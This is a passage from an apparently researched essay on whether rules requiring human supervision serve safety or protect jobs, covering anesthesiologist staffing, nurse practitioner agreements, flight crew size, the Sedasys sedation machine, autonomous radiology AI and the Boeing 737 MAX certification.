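*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) compared patients by how many overlapping operations, on average, their anesthesiologist was covering. Burns and colleagues calculated this number from the times when anesthesiologists signed in and out of each case, using records of major operations at 23 American hospitals from 2010 to 2017. They matched patients who had similar health, operations and hospitals. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication.

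| Overlapping operations per anesthesiologist | Patients | Death or major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is about one more patient with a bad outcome per 145 operations, which is a serious harm if the staffing causes it. Some of the study's authors are anesthesiologists, whose profession benefits if hospitals decide they need more of them, but the study is large and the risk rises with each step.

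Nobody assigned the staffing levels at random, though. A hospital may stretch its anesthesiologists on the same days it is short of surgeons, ward nurses and beds, and matching patients by hospital doesn't remove that problem. The complications also include infections and bleeding, which often have more to do with the surgery than with the anesthesia. The figures don't show whether patients suffered because the doctor missed the induction, planned the anesthesia in a hurry, or arrived late in an emergency. Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist on the team, said in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that covering four rooms is possible but should be kept for situations where it seems safe, and his own hospital rarely does it.

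### Why the two findings don't conflict

Dulisse and Cromwell found no harm when states dropped a supervision rule, while Burns and colleagues found more harm when supervisors had less time. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Dulisse and Cromwell looked at the removal of a legal requirement that a surgeon could meet by being in the room anyway, whereas Burns and colleagues compared how much of a specialist's attention was available to each patient.

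The studies also differ in size. Burns and colleagues compared more than 300,000 patients to find a rise from 5.06 to 5.75 per cent, a relative increase of about 14 per cent. Dulisse and Cromwell had about 6,000 patients whose nurse worked without an anesthesiologist after an opt-out, so they would probably have missed an effect that small even if it existed.

Neither study shows whether a nurse does better alone or with an anesthesiologist who is also covering three other rooms, and nobody seems to have tested this. Burns and colleagues studied only teams with an anesthesiologist. Thin supervision may be worse than none if a nurse who expects help waits for it instead of acting. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate puts in less effort when a superior is more likely to overrule them. But it is just as possible that a doctor who appears for five minutes at the right time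 prevents a disaster.

### Paying for a doctor's agreement

Anesthesiologists work in the same building as the nurses they direct. Nurse practitioners can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, but some states require them to have a collaborating doctor, who often works somewhere else. North Carolina requires an agreement with a doctor for a nurse practitioner's whole career, according to AANP's *State Policy Fact Sheet* (2025). The Carolina Journal described a clinic owner there with over 1,000 patients who had 30 days to find a supervising doctor or close. She paid the doctor $500 a month for each nurse practitioner she employed. After the first six months, the law required the doctor and nurse practitioner to meet only twice a year, so the fee comes to $3,000 per meeting if the doctor does no more than that.

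Martin and Alexander (2019), in *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, surveyed 8,701 nurses with advanced training in 29 states, most of them nurse practitioners. One in five of those with a collaborative practice agreement said that they or their employer paid a doctor for it. Those who paid out of their own pockets to maintain the agreement paid a median of $500 a month and at most $4,167. About 57 per cent said the doctor reviewed patient records, and half spoke with the doctor in person at least once a month.

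Fees were more common when the doctor was further away. About 13 per cent of nurses whose doctor worked in the same office reported a fee, compared with about 35 per cent of those whose doctor worked outside their town. The fees therefore go disproportionately to doctors who are badly placed to see what the nurse is doing. This doesn't prove that doctors charge more for doing less, because a doctor in the same practice may already profit from the nurse's work and have other reasons to help, while a distant doctor may have no reason to sign except the money.

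*Exploring Collaborative Practice Agreements Between Nurse Practitioners And Physicians* (Ritter, 2019) found that 24 per cent of nurse practitioners in Florida had agreements that set no terms for the doctor's part. Ten per cent paid the doctor themselves, and they were more likely than the others to have such an agreement. Paying the doctor and having an agreement without these terms were both more common among nurse practitioners who were self-employed or worked outside hospitals, which may explain part of the link. *Nurse Practitioner State-Required Collaborative Practice Agreements* (Ritter, Bowles and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the agreements often brought few or no benefits while adding to the cost of care.

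A survey of 1,486 nurse practitioners in North Carolina suggests that legally required supervision can involve little oversight. JUCM's *NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians* reports that 34.8 per cent had never been at the same site as their supervising doctor in the previous six months, and another 9.8 per cent rarely had. The doctor never reviewed notes or care plans for 45.2 per cent of respondents. Nearly 60 per cent disagreed that having a supervisor helped them practise effectively.

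These are nurse practitioners' own accounts, presented at their professional association's annual meeting, and people who resent the rule may have been more likely to respond. A doctor can also help without visiting. Only 30.8 per cent said they could rarely or never discuss a patient's care while seeing the patient, so most could get advice at least some of the time. Access to that advice may be the most useful part of the arrangement for a nurse who knows when to ask.

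Supervision would be easier to defend if it went mainly to beginners, and to some extent it does. *An Assessment of Physician Supervision of Nurse Practitioners* (Rudner and Kung, 2017) found that doctors reviewed fewer records for nurse practitioners with more experience. But some complete novices had no oversight, while some nurse practitioners with over 20 years of experience had a great deal. Fees were even less closely tied to experience. After adjusting for other factors, Martin and Alexander found no significant difference between beginners and experienced nurses in how often anyone paid a fee.

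### The case for a doctor's skill

Doctors may still have something to offer. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared doctors with nurse practitioners in emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which treats former members of the armed forces and lets nurse practitioners work independently. The data covered 1.1 million cases at 44 sites, with 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 doctors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest*. Chan and Chen used differences in patients' chances of seeing one or the other that were unrelated to how ill they were, which makes the comparison fairer than one in which the sicker patients go to doctors.

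The nurse practitioners did worse on average. Their patients stayed 11 per cent longer and had 20 per cent more preventable hospital admissions within 30 days, according to the American Medical Association's *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*. The association represents doctors and campaigns for supervision. An early draft by Chan and Chen put the rise in medical costs at 7 per cent. Nurse practitioners earn less than doctors, but a later summary of *The Productivity of Professions* says the extra costs exceeded the savings on pay. The Emergency Nurses Association had concerns about the method and said the study played down what nurse practitioners contribute, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*.

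The study is good evidence against simply replacing emergency doctors with nurse practitioners. It is weaker evidence for supervision, because it compares nurse practitioners working alone with doctors treating patients themselves and includes no supervised nurse practitioners. A doctor's skill can help a nurse practitioner's patients only if the doctor hears about them, and in North Carolina many doctors apparently didn't.

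The two professions also overlapped a lot in performance. If we pick one nurse practitioner and one doctor at random from the study, the nurse practitioner does better 38 per cent of the time. A law that assigns supervisors by job title alone could therefore often put the weaker clinician in charge of the stronger one. *Emergency Physician Assessment of Productivity and Supervision Practices* reports that in 2021 Florida raised the number of physician assistants one doctor may supervise from four to ten and set no limit for nurse practitioners. It adds that little is known about how much supervision is safe, so lawmakers have little to guide them in setting such limits.

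### What $500 a month can buy

A hypothetical example shows when a supervision fee might be worth paying. Suppose a nurse practitioner sees 300 patients a month, and 1.2 per cent of them have a preventable hospital admission, compared with 1 per cent if doctors treated them. This is the same relative gap that Chan and Chen found. A supervisor who closed half of this gap would prevent 0.3 admissions a month. If each admission costs $10,000, that is worth $3,000, six times the typical $500 fee. If the supervisor never looks at a case, the fee prevents no admissions and only gives the nurse practitioner permission to stay open.

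At $150 an hour, however, the fee pays for only 200 minutes, or 40 seconds per patient, so a doctor who tried to review every case would approve most of them without properly checking them. The doctor would do better to read a sample of the notes and spend most of the time on cases the nurse finds difficult. The agreements could require this, but many of those in Florida required nothing of the doctor.

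Medicare's payment for directing anesthesia is better designed, because it requires the doctor to be present at specific moments, and hospitals already record many of the times needed to check this. But it pays the same half fee per operation whether the doctor covers two rooms or four. The evidence from both professions gives little support for paying someone to be available only on paper. The case for paying for a skilled person's time with the patient is stronger, but under the present fee an anesthesiologist brings in more money by covering more rooms and giving each patient less time.

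## Do workers defend human control to protect their jobs?

When a new machine could lead to the removal of a rule that protects jobs, the workers usually argue that dropping the rule would be dangerous. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but they may also be right, and they often know the work better than anyone else. The companies that want to drop the rule have an interest too, because they expect to save on wages. We therefore can't judge whether a rule is useful only by who gains from it, and we need the safety evidence as well.

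### The third seat in the cockpit

Most early jet airliners carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who looked after the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems. By the late 1960s manufacturers had automated enough of this work to build jets that two people could fly, including the Boeing 737. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), an American pilots' union, wanted to keep the third crew member. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, the first 737s had a crew of three partly because of the union's policy.

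In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a new jet, the DC-9-80, for a crew of two, and the pilots' union, ALPA, objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that a deal with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981 and led to a presidential task force. Its three members came from outside the unions and the airlines, although the chairman had once run the FAA. They had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the new generation of airliners.

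The unions argued that a third crew member eased the workload in difficult moments, could help if a pilot fell ill, and helped spot other aircraft. The manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had left the third crew member with too little to do, and that a bored crew member can distract the others. In the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) compared the accident records of American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

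| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on the 747, which a smaller crew would not have prevented. For crew-related accidents, two-person crews look slightly safer per departure and three-person crews look safer per hour. The task force preferred the per-departure rate because most accidents happen near airports.

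It concluded that two-person aircraft were "at least as safe", which is a little stronger than the figures support. The rates imply that only about 23 of the 74 crew-related accidents involved two-person crews. With so few accidents, the comparison could have missed a true rate per departure that was a third higher for two-person crews than for three-person crews.

Boeing and ALPA had each based a claim on statistics that suited them, and the task force rejected both. Boeing claimed that two-person jets had the better record, but the task force pointed out that crew size had made no evident difference in most of the accidents. ALPA got the opposite result for short and medium flights by counting propeller aircraft, which had more crew-related accidents, among the two-person jets.

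Some evidence suggested that a third crew member helped to spot other aircraft. In near-collisions that three-person crews reported and had noticed in time to avoid, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases. That is about what we would expect if all three were equally likely to see it first, so the third person was clearly keeping a lookout. But we can't tell how often one of the pilots would have seen the other aircraft a moment later. Three-person crews also reported more near-collisions than two-person crews, 25 per million departures against 15. Pilots chose whether to report these incidents, so these figures are only weak evidence.

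The task force decided that safety did not justify a third crew member. It also rejected the idea that the unions cared only about jobs, arguing that pilots would gain nothing from costs that ruined their employers. This argument is weak if every airline must carry a third crew member, because then no airline loses customers to a rival with smaller crews. A more convincing sign of sincerity is that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. Only those who flew in crews of three doubted that two was as safe.

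Two-person crews later became standard even on the largest new airliners, which no longer carried a flight engineer. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since, but airliners also gained better collision warnings, terrain warnings and engines, so we can't credit the smaller crews. Still, if removing the engineer had made flying much more dangerous, we would probably see it in the accident record. ALPA itself came to accept two pilots and now defends that number.

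### One pilot during the cruise

Very long flights carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. Some manufacturers want one pilot to be able to fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight. Regulators call this "extended minimum-crew operations". A flight that now needs three pilots could operate with two. A more ambitious proposal, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot on the aircraft.

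Money also matters to both sides of the debate over smaller flight crews. A research report quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation says that airlines often want smaller crews for economic reasons, either to save on pilots' pay or because they struggle to find and train enough pilots. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* describes the pilots' unions as worried about safety and job security.

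Some of the unions' evidence is poor. A white paper on the site Cleared to Dream refers to an estimated 50 million events in which human intervention prevented an accident, and credits teams of at least two pilots. But airliners already carry at least two pilots, so such a team gets the credit for every rescue, including those one pilot could have managed. Comparing crews of different sizes is more informative, and ALPA cites studies in which two-pilot crews kept to the flight path better than smaller crews did. It also points out that a second pilot can notice the first one's errors and take over if the first falls ill.

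The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre study the safety of lone-pilot cruising. EASA gave the industry's needs among its reasons for the project, so it did not begin as an attempt to protect pilots' jobs. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the study's conclusion, published in June 2025, that an "equivalent level of safety" for lone-pilot cruising "can currently not be demonstrated".

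EASA then paused its work towards new rules. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025), it wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. AVweb lists some of what the cockpit would need, including ways to manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. The pause left in place the international requirement, described in *Single-pilot airline operations*, for at least two pilots on a large commercial aircraft.

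ALPA had much the same interest in 1981 as in 2025, but the safety evidence went against its position the first time and mostly supported it the second. By 1981, two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures, which gave the task force a long record to examine. Airlines have no similar record of flying large jets with one pilot, so EASA's conclusion means that nobody has shown cruising with one pilot to be as safe as cruising with two, not that anyone has measured how much more dangerous it is. Requiring proof before removing a pilot makes sense when a mistake could kill hundreds of people, but it also protects pilots' jobs until someone can collect that proof.

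### A machine that sedates patients

Sedasys, a machine Johnson & Johnson stopped selling in 2016, sedated patients during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. It used propofol, a fast-acting drug that can stop a patient's breathing. The drug's US label reserves it for people trained in general anesthesia, but with Sedasys, a nurse could give it under the direction of the doctor doing the examination.

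The nurse or doctor entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose and ran the pump. It measured the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also checked whether the patient was responsive by giving a sound and a vibration and waiting for the patient to squeeze a handset. If oxygen or breathing fell too low, the machine sounded an alarm and stopped the drug. Only a person could raise the dose rate, and they had to wait three minutes between increases.

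The manufacturer tested it on 1,000 patients at eight American sites in 2007. Half of them, chosen at random, had Sedasys. The other half had the usual sedation of the time, in which a nurse gave older drugs under the doctor's direction. These are some of the results in the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013):

| Result | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen during colonoscopy | 5% | 15% |
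| Low oxygen during upper examination | 12% | 17% |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctor's satisfaction with colonoscopy sedation, out of 100 | 92 | 76 |
| Deeper sedation than intended, all patients | 2.4% | 1.0% |

The last row represents 12 patients against 5, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody sedated by the machine died or needed to go to hospital, but only 496 patients had Sedasys, so the trial could have missed a serious complication that affects 1 patient in 200. The trial suggests that a nurse with Sedasys did better than a nurse with the older drugs, at least for colonoscopies, but it didn't compare the machine with an anesthesiologist.

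Anesthesiologists had a lot to lose from Sedasys, a sedation machine. PublicSource's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists*, drawing on the Washington Post, reported that sedation cost about $2,000 with an anesthesiologist and $150 to $200 with the machine. If a tenth of the roughly 14 million colonoscopies Americans had each year had switched from an anesthesiologist to Sedasys, spending on sedation would have fallen by roughly $2.5 billion a year.

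The American Society of Anesthesiologists argued against Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted anesthesia device before an FDA advisory panel, which nevertheless voted 8 to 2 in 2009 to recommend approval with conditions. The FDA rejected the device in 2010. The society welcomed the decision, and Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Responds to FDA’s Rejection of Johnson & Johnson’s Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists a lack of safety data among the society's concerns. The FDA similarly thought that some patients had been sedated too deeply, and that nobody had tested whether the manufacturer's training would prepare nurses and doctors to deal with this.

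The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013 only for healthy adults. It required one team member to focus solely on managing the sedation and an anesthesia professional to be on site in case of an emergency. The second requirement preserved part of the anesthesiologists' role and ruled out clinics without an anesthesia professional on site.

Unlike most rules that require a human, this one came with studies that could have ended it. In one study of 866 patients, the team had to respond to every alarm, and the FDA might keep the rule after a single confirmed failure. In another, of 7,430 patients, the FDA might keep it after two rescues by an anesthesia professional, or after one if poor training was the cause. The larger study had a possible conflict of interest, because anesthesia professionals decided when to step in and the study tested whether they needed to be present. The protocol partly guarded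 against this by counting only hands-on rescues after the team had failed, and by requiring an investigation of each.

Johnson & Johnson announced in March 2016 that it would stop selling the machine. Gapinski reports in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* that only a handful of facilities had used it and that the company said it wanted to invest in products with better prospects. The company was also cutting about 3,000 jobs in its medical device business. *Case study*, from a National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics study of failed innovations, attributes the failure to a lack of demand, and lists both the anesthesiologists' opposition and the small number of procedures the machine could be used for.

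The machine also had commercial weaknesses. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) says that its dosing was too slow for clinics that treat many patients in quick succession, and that neither patients nor doctors were satisfied with moderate sedation, the deepest the FDA allowed it to provide. Both authors work in anesthesiology departments, but the three-minute wait in the FDA's description supports their point about speed. The doctors in the trial liked Sedasys better than the older drugs, but many clinics could instead choose an anesthesiologist and deeper sedation. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* describes a serious recall in 2015, after disinfectants had damaged the machine's plastic. The recall probably hurt sales too.

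The anesthesiologists' opposition may have made all this worse, but nobody can say how many machines Johnson & Johnson would have sold without it. The commercial failure is also weak evidence about safety, since a safe machine can sell badly.

### Who signs the X-ray report?

American billing rules already do much to keep radiologists involved, so radiologists don't need to campaign for a rule that does. Medicare splits the payment for a scan into one part for taking the images and another for a doctor's interpretation, and billing guidelines treat a signed written report as part of the service. Private insurers use the same billing codes. A hospital that let an AI report on a chest X-ray without a doctor therefore normally couldn't collect the interpretation fee. For mammograms, federal law also requires a qualified doctor to interpret the images.

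Suppose a hospital earns a $10 interpretation fee only if a radiologist signs the report. A full reading costs $8 of the radiologist's time, a glance at an AI's draft costs $1, and the AI costs $2 per scan. The hospital then keeps $2 from a full reading without AI and $7 from a glance at the AI's draft, and it loses $2 if the AI reports alone. A quick signature is the most profitable option, whether or not the radiologist's glance catches anything. The figures are invented, but the order stays the same as long as the fee requires a signature and doesn't depend on how carefully the radiologist reads.

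Payers can change this. Since 2021, the United States has had a billing code that lets clinics charge for having software examine photographs of the retina and report the result without a doctor.

The American College of Radiology, which represents the profession, argues for keeping radiologists involved on safety grounds. In a 2020 letter to the FDA, it and the Radiological Society of North America said that AI working alone was not close to being safe enough. According to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, this included programs that only pick out normal scans. The groups worried that nobody had good criteria for showing that a program that worked at one hospital would work at others. This worry is reasonable, because hospitals have different scanners and patients, and a radiologist may notice when a program starts to fail.

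Hospitals can also investigate this worry. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first standards for using AI in imaging and described a registry that tracks how well AI performs in practice, according to its *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. If the registry also recorded what radiologists changed in the AI's reports and whether those changes were right, it could show which scans need a radiologist's signature. The College would then be collecting evidence that could reduce its members' work, so it would be worth having someone else analyse the data too.

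Europe has gone further in letting AI report on scans without a radiologist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European clearance for a program that reports on chest X-rays with no abnormalities. In September 2026 the German company Vara received the first such clearance for mammograms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Most European screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, and Vara estimates that about 97 per cent are normal. Its program can report the obviously normal ones on its own, and at least one radiologist reads the rest, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026).

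If a programme screens 10,000 women with two readings each, radiologists do 20,000 readings. If the AI cleared half of the women and the rest still had two readings, radiologists would do 10,000. They would mainly lose readings in which there was almost never anything to find. Radiologists are in short supply, so many may welcome this. The important safety figure is how many cancers the AI misses in the scans it clears, compared with how many two radiologists would have missed in them. High overall accuracy could hide a poor result here because nearly all the scans are normal.

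AI that writes reports has not got as far in the United States. In 2026, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two programs that draft them, one from Aidoc (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and one from Harrison.ai (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). This status speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow a company to sell the product. Aidoc's program writes only a preliminary report.

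### What workers keep from their employers

Unions and professional bodies argue in public, where others can check their claims. An individual worker can resist a new technology more quietly by overriding its good advice or by telling the employer it doesn't work.

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry, Chaudry and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, in which some workers misled owners about the value of a new cutting method. The researchers invented the method, which wasted less material, and gave it to a random selection of firms. Nearly all of these firms stood to gain, but few had adopted it 15 months later. The cutters earned a fixed amount per piece, so they gained nothing from reducing waste, and the new method slowed them down at first.

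The researchers then went back to the firms that had received the technology. In a random subset, they offered one cutter and one printer at each firm about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they knew how to use it. Significantly more of these firms adopted it. The payment was small compared with what a firm could save, so the owners could have offered it themselves if they had known about the problem. There were few firms, and the workers feared lower pay more than losing their jobs. Even so, the experiment changed the workers' incentives and little else, unlike any of the disputes over pilots and doctors.

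Field evidence is thin on whether people who fear replacement override good advice more often. A high rate of bad overrides would not be enough to show that they do, since most judges in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues overrode the algorithm badly even though it did not threaten their jobs. A fair test would give two groups of overseers the same AI and the same cases, and guarantee the jobs of one group, chosen at random, regardless of the AI's results. If fear of replacement matters, the group without the guarantee should reject more of the AI's correct recommendations, especially when managers are using the override rate to decide whether they still need a human.

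## What happened when aircraft makers' own staff certified safety?

The pilots and anesthesiologists in those disputes could protect their jobs by arguing that the work needed more human control. Some Boeing engineers face the opposite pressure. They decide, on behalf of the FAA, whether their employer's aircraft meet federal safety rules. Boeing pays their salaries, and their objections can delay a product in which the company has invested billions of dollars.

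### How the FAA hands over its checks

An American airliner needs a type certificate, which approves its design. Each finished plane also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The manufacturer must show that it complied with the rules, and the FAA must find that it did. For more than 50 years the FAA has let qualified people outside the agency make some of these findings. Regulators in other countries do the same, because manufacturers' engineers know the products well and there is far too much for officials to check.

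The FAA used to individually appoint the aircraft makers' employees who certified safety, and each of them dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it set up Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole company. An experienced company such as Boeing chooses and manages the employees who certify safety. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees. The FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

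The authorised representatives also communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing's managers and advisers. The FAA had wanted fewer questions from individual engineers, but the arrangement made it harder for an engineer with a doubt to raise it with the agency directly.

The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep the new or critical parts for itself, but in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

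### When objecting is the costly choice

An engineer who objects to a design may pay for it with a bad appraisal or a missed promotion. Call this cost c. An engineer who approves a dangerous design may face guilt, disgrace or the loss of the right to approve designs. Call this cost L. If q is the engineer's estimate of the chance that the design is dangerous, it pays to object only when

qL > c, or q > c/L.

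If c is $10,000 and L is $200,000, the engineer objects only if the chance of danger is above 5 per cent. Passengers would want the engineer to object at a far lower chance.

A fee for each check doesn't affect whether an overseer agrees or objects, because the overseer collects it either way. But a Boeing engineer keeps the role and the employer's goodwill by agreeing. Credit rating agencies are in a similar position when a bond's issuer pays for its rating. An overseer who gains by agreeing also has less reason to look for problems, since a small doubt wouldn't change their decision.

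The 2005 reform may have lowered L. The House committee quotes a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems. The engineer told The Seattle Times that people used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone. But the FAA was slow to remove people even under the old system. In one case, more than three years passed between the agency's first concerns about a representative's work and the end of the appointment.

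### The software on the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the plane handled when its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. In some manoeuvres, pilots pulling back on the controls would feel the resistance slacken, which FAA rules do not allow. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

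Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS seem unremarkable. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million on this contract alone.

The table shows how knowledge of the software's risks spread inside Boeing, and how much of it reached the FAA.

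| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates by mistake, and calls the result "catastrophic" | The House committee found no evidence that Boeing passed this on |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative approves | Early briefings present MCAS as a change to that system |
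| December 2015 | An authorised representative asks whether the failure of one sensor could mislead MCAS | Nobody passes on the question |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful version | FAA test pilots learn of it, but the offices responsible for pilot training and for supervising Boeing do not |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorised representative raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | Nobody passes on the concerns |

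The redesigned version of MCAS was more powerful than the original but had fewer safeguards. The original could act only at high speed, when both the angle-of-attack sensor and a second instrument indicated an extreme manoeuvre, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. The redesigned version also worked at low speed, where it needed only the angle-of-attack sensor and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated.

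Boeing had rated a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must happen less than once in a billion hours and must not result from a single fault. The lower rating made it easier for Boeing to rely on one sensor. In choosing it, Boeing also assumed that pilots would react quickly. Federal guidance assumes a reaction time of four seconds for this kind of problem, but the test pilot had taken more than twice as long. The House committee found that Boeing made the system more powerful without then re-evaluating it or analysing what a failure would do.

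Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed did not know the software had changed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the 737 MAX's certification work to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found that the FAA had at first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated those too.

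The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. In March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board, and regulators around the world grounded the plane.

### What the authorised representatives noticed

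An authorised representative on the MAX programme identified weaknesses that later contributed to both crashes, and raised them with colleagues more than two years before the first one. The FAA never heard about them, and a lack of skill or attention can't explain why.

Fear for their career could explain why the engineer didn't pass on the concern, but there are other possible explanations. No rule required authorised representatives to report such concerns. Boeing's test pilots played down the June 2016 warning, and the engineer may have trusted their judgement. Boeing reviewed the problem of repeated activation, decided it broke no real requirement and made minor changes. At least four authorised representatives also knew about the 2012 simulator result and didn't report it. They may have thought sharing test data was someone else's job.

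In 2017, Boeing discovered that an alert meant to tell MAX pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed didn't work on more than 80 per cent of the planes. An authorised representative agreed to put off the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the fault by the time of the first crash. The alert was not critical to safety, but it was part of the approved design, so the planes didn't match what the FAA had certified.

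Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. Its lawyers told the House committee that employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and described it as new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA knew MCAS existed, but found that the details had reached separate groups in fragments. It believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood the system, they would probably have discovered how dangerous it could be.

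Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's independent inspector general also found that the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the FAA and Boeing had nevertheless followed the established process. If so, better compliance with the existing rules would not have been enough.

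### How many felt pressure?

By December 2015, the FAA had found that Boeing's authorised representatives, employees who were meant to represent the agency, were representing the company instead. That month, Boeing settled a series of FAA cases, paying $12 million at first and risking another $24 million if it broke the agreement. The settlement barred the two people in charge of the authorised representatives from advocating for the company.

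In November 2016, at the height of work to certify the MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee they had known about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

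These figures don't measure how many people approved something they shouldn't have. The House committee writes in one place that these employees had "experienced" undue pressure and in another that they had perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim. People with a grievance may have been keener to respond, while those most afraid of their managers may not have trusted a survey run by their employer. Still, Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on some of these employees. The worry about reporting such pressure matters most for the choice between objecting and approving, because it suggests that nearly a third of the respondents thought c was more than zero.

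### Would government inspectors have done better?

Boeing influenced even FAA officials, who don't depend on it for their salaries. The House committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including disputes over protecting the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

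An FAA survey between October 2019 and February 2020 found similar worries among the agency's safety staff. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only 1,814 of 7,147 people responded to the survey, so the results may not represent everyone.

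The FAA also didn't have enough people to take the work back. If each of Boeing's 1,500 authorised representatives spent only a tenth of their time on FAA findings, replacing them would take 150 full-time engineers, more than six times the 24 in the office that supervised them. Some of those 24 were new and had little certification experience. The engineers who spotted the weaknesses in MCAS worked for Boeing, so a system that excluded manufacturers' employees would lose some of the best-informed checks.

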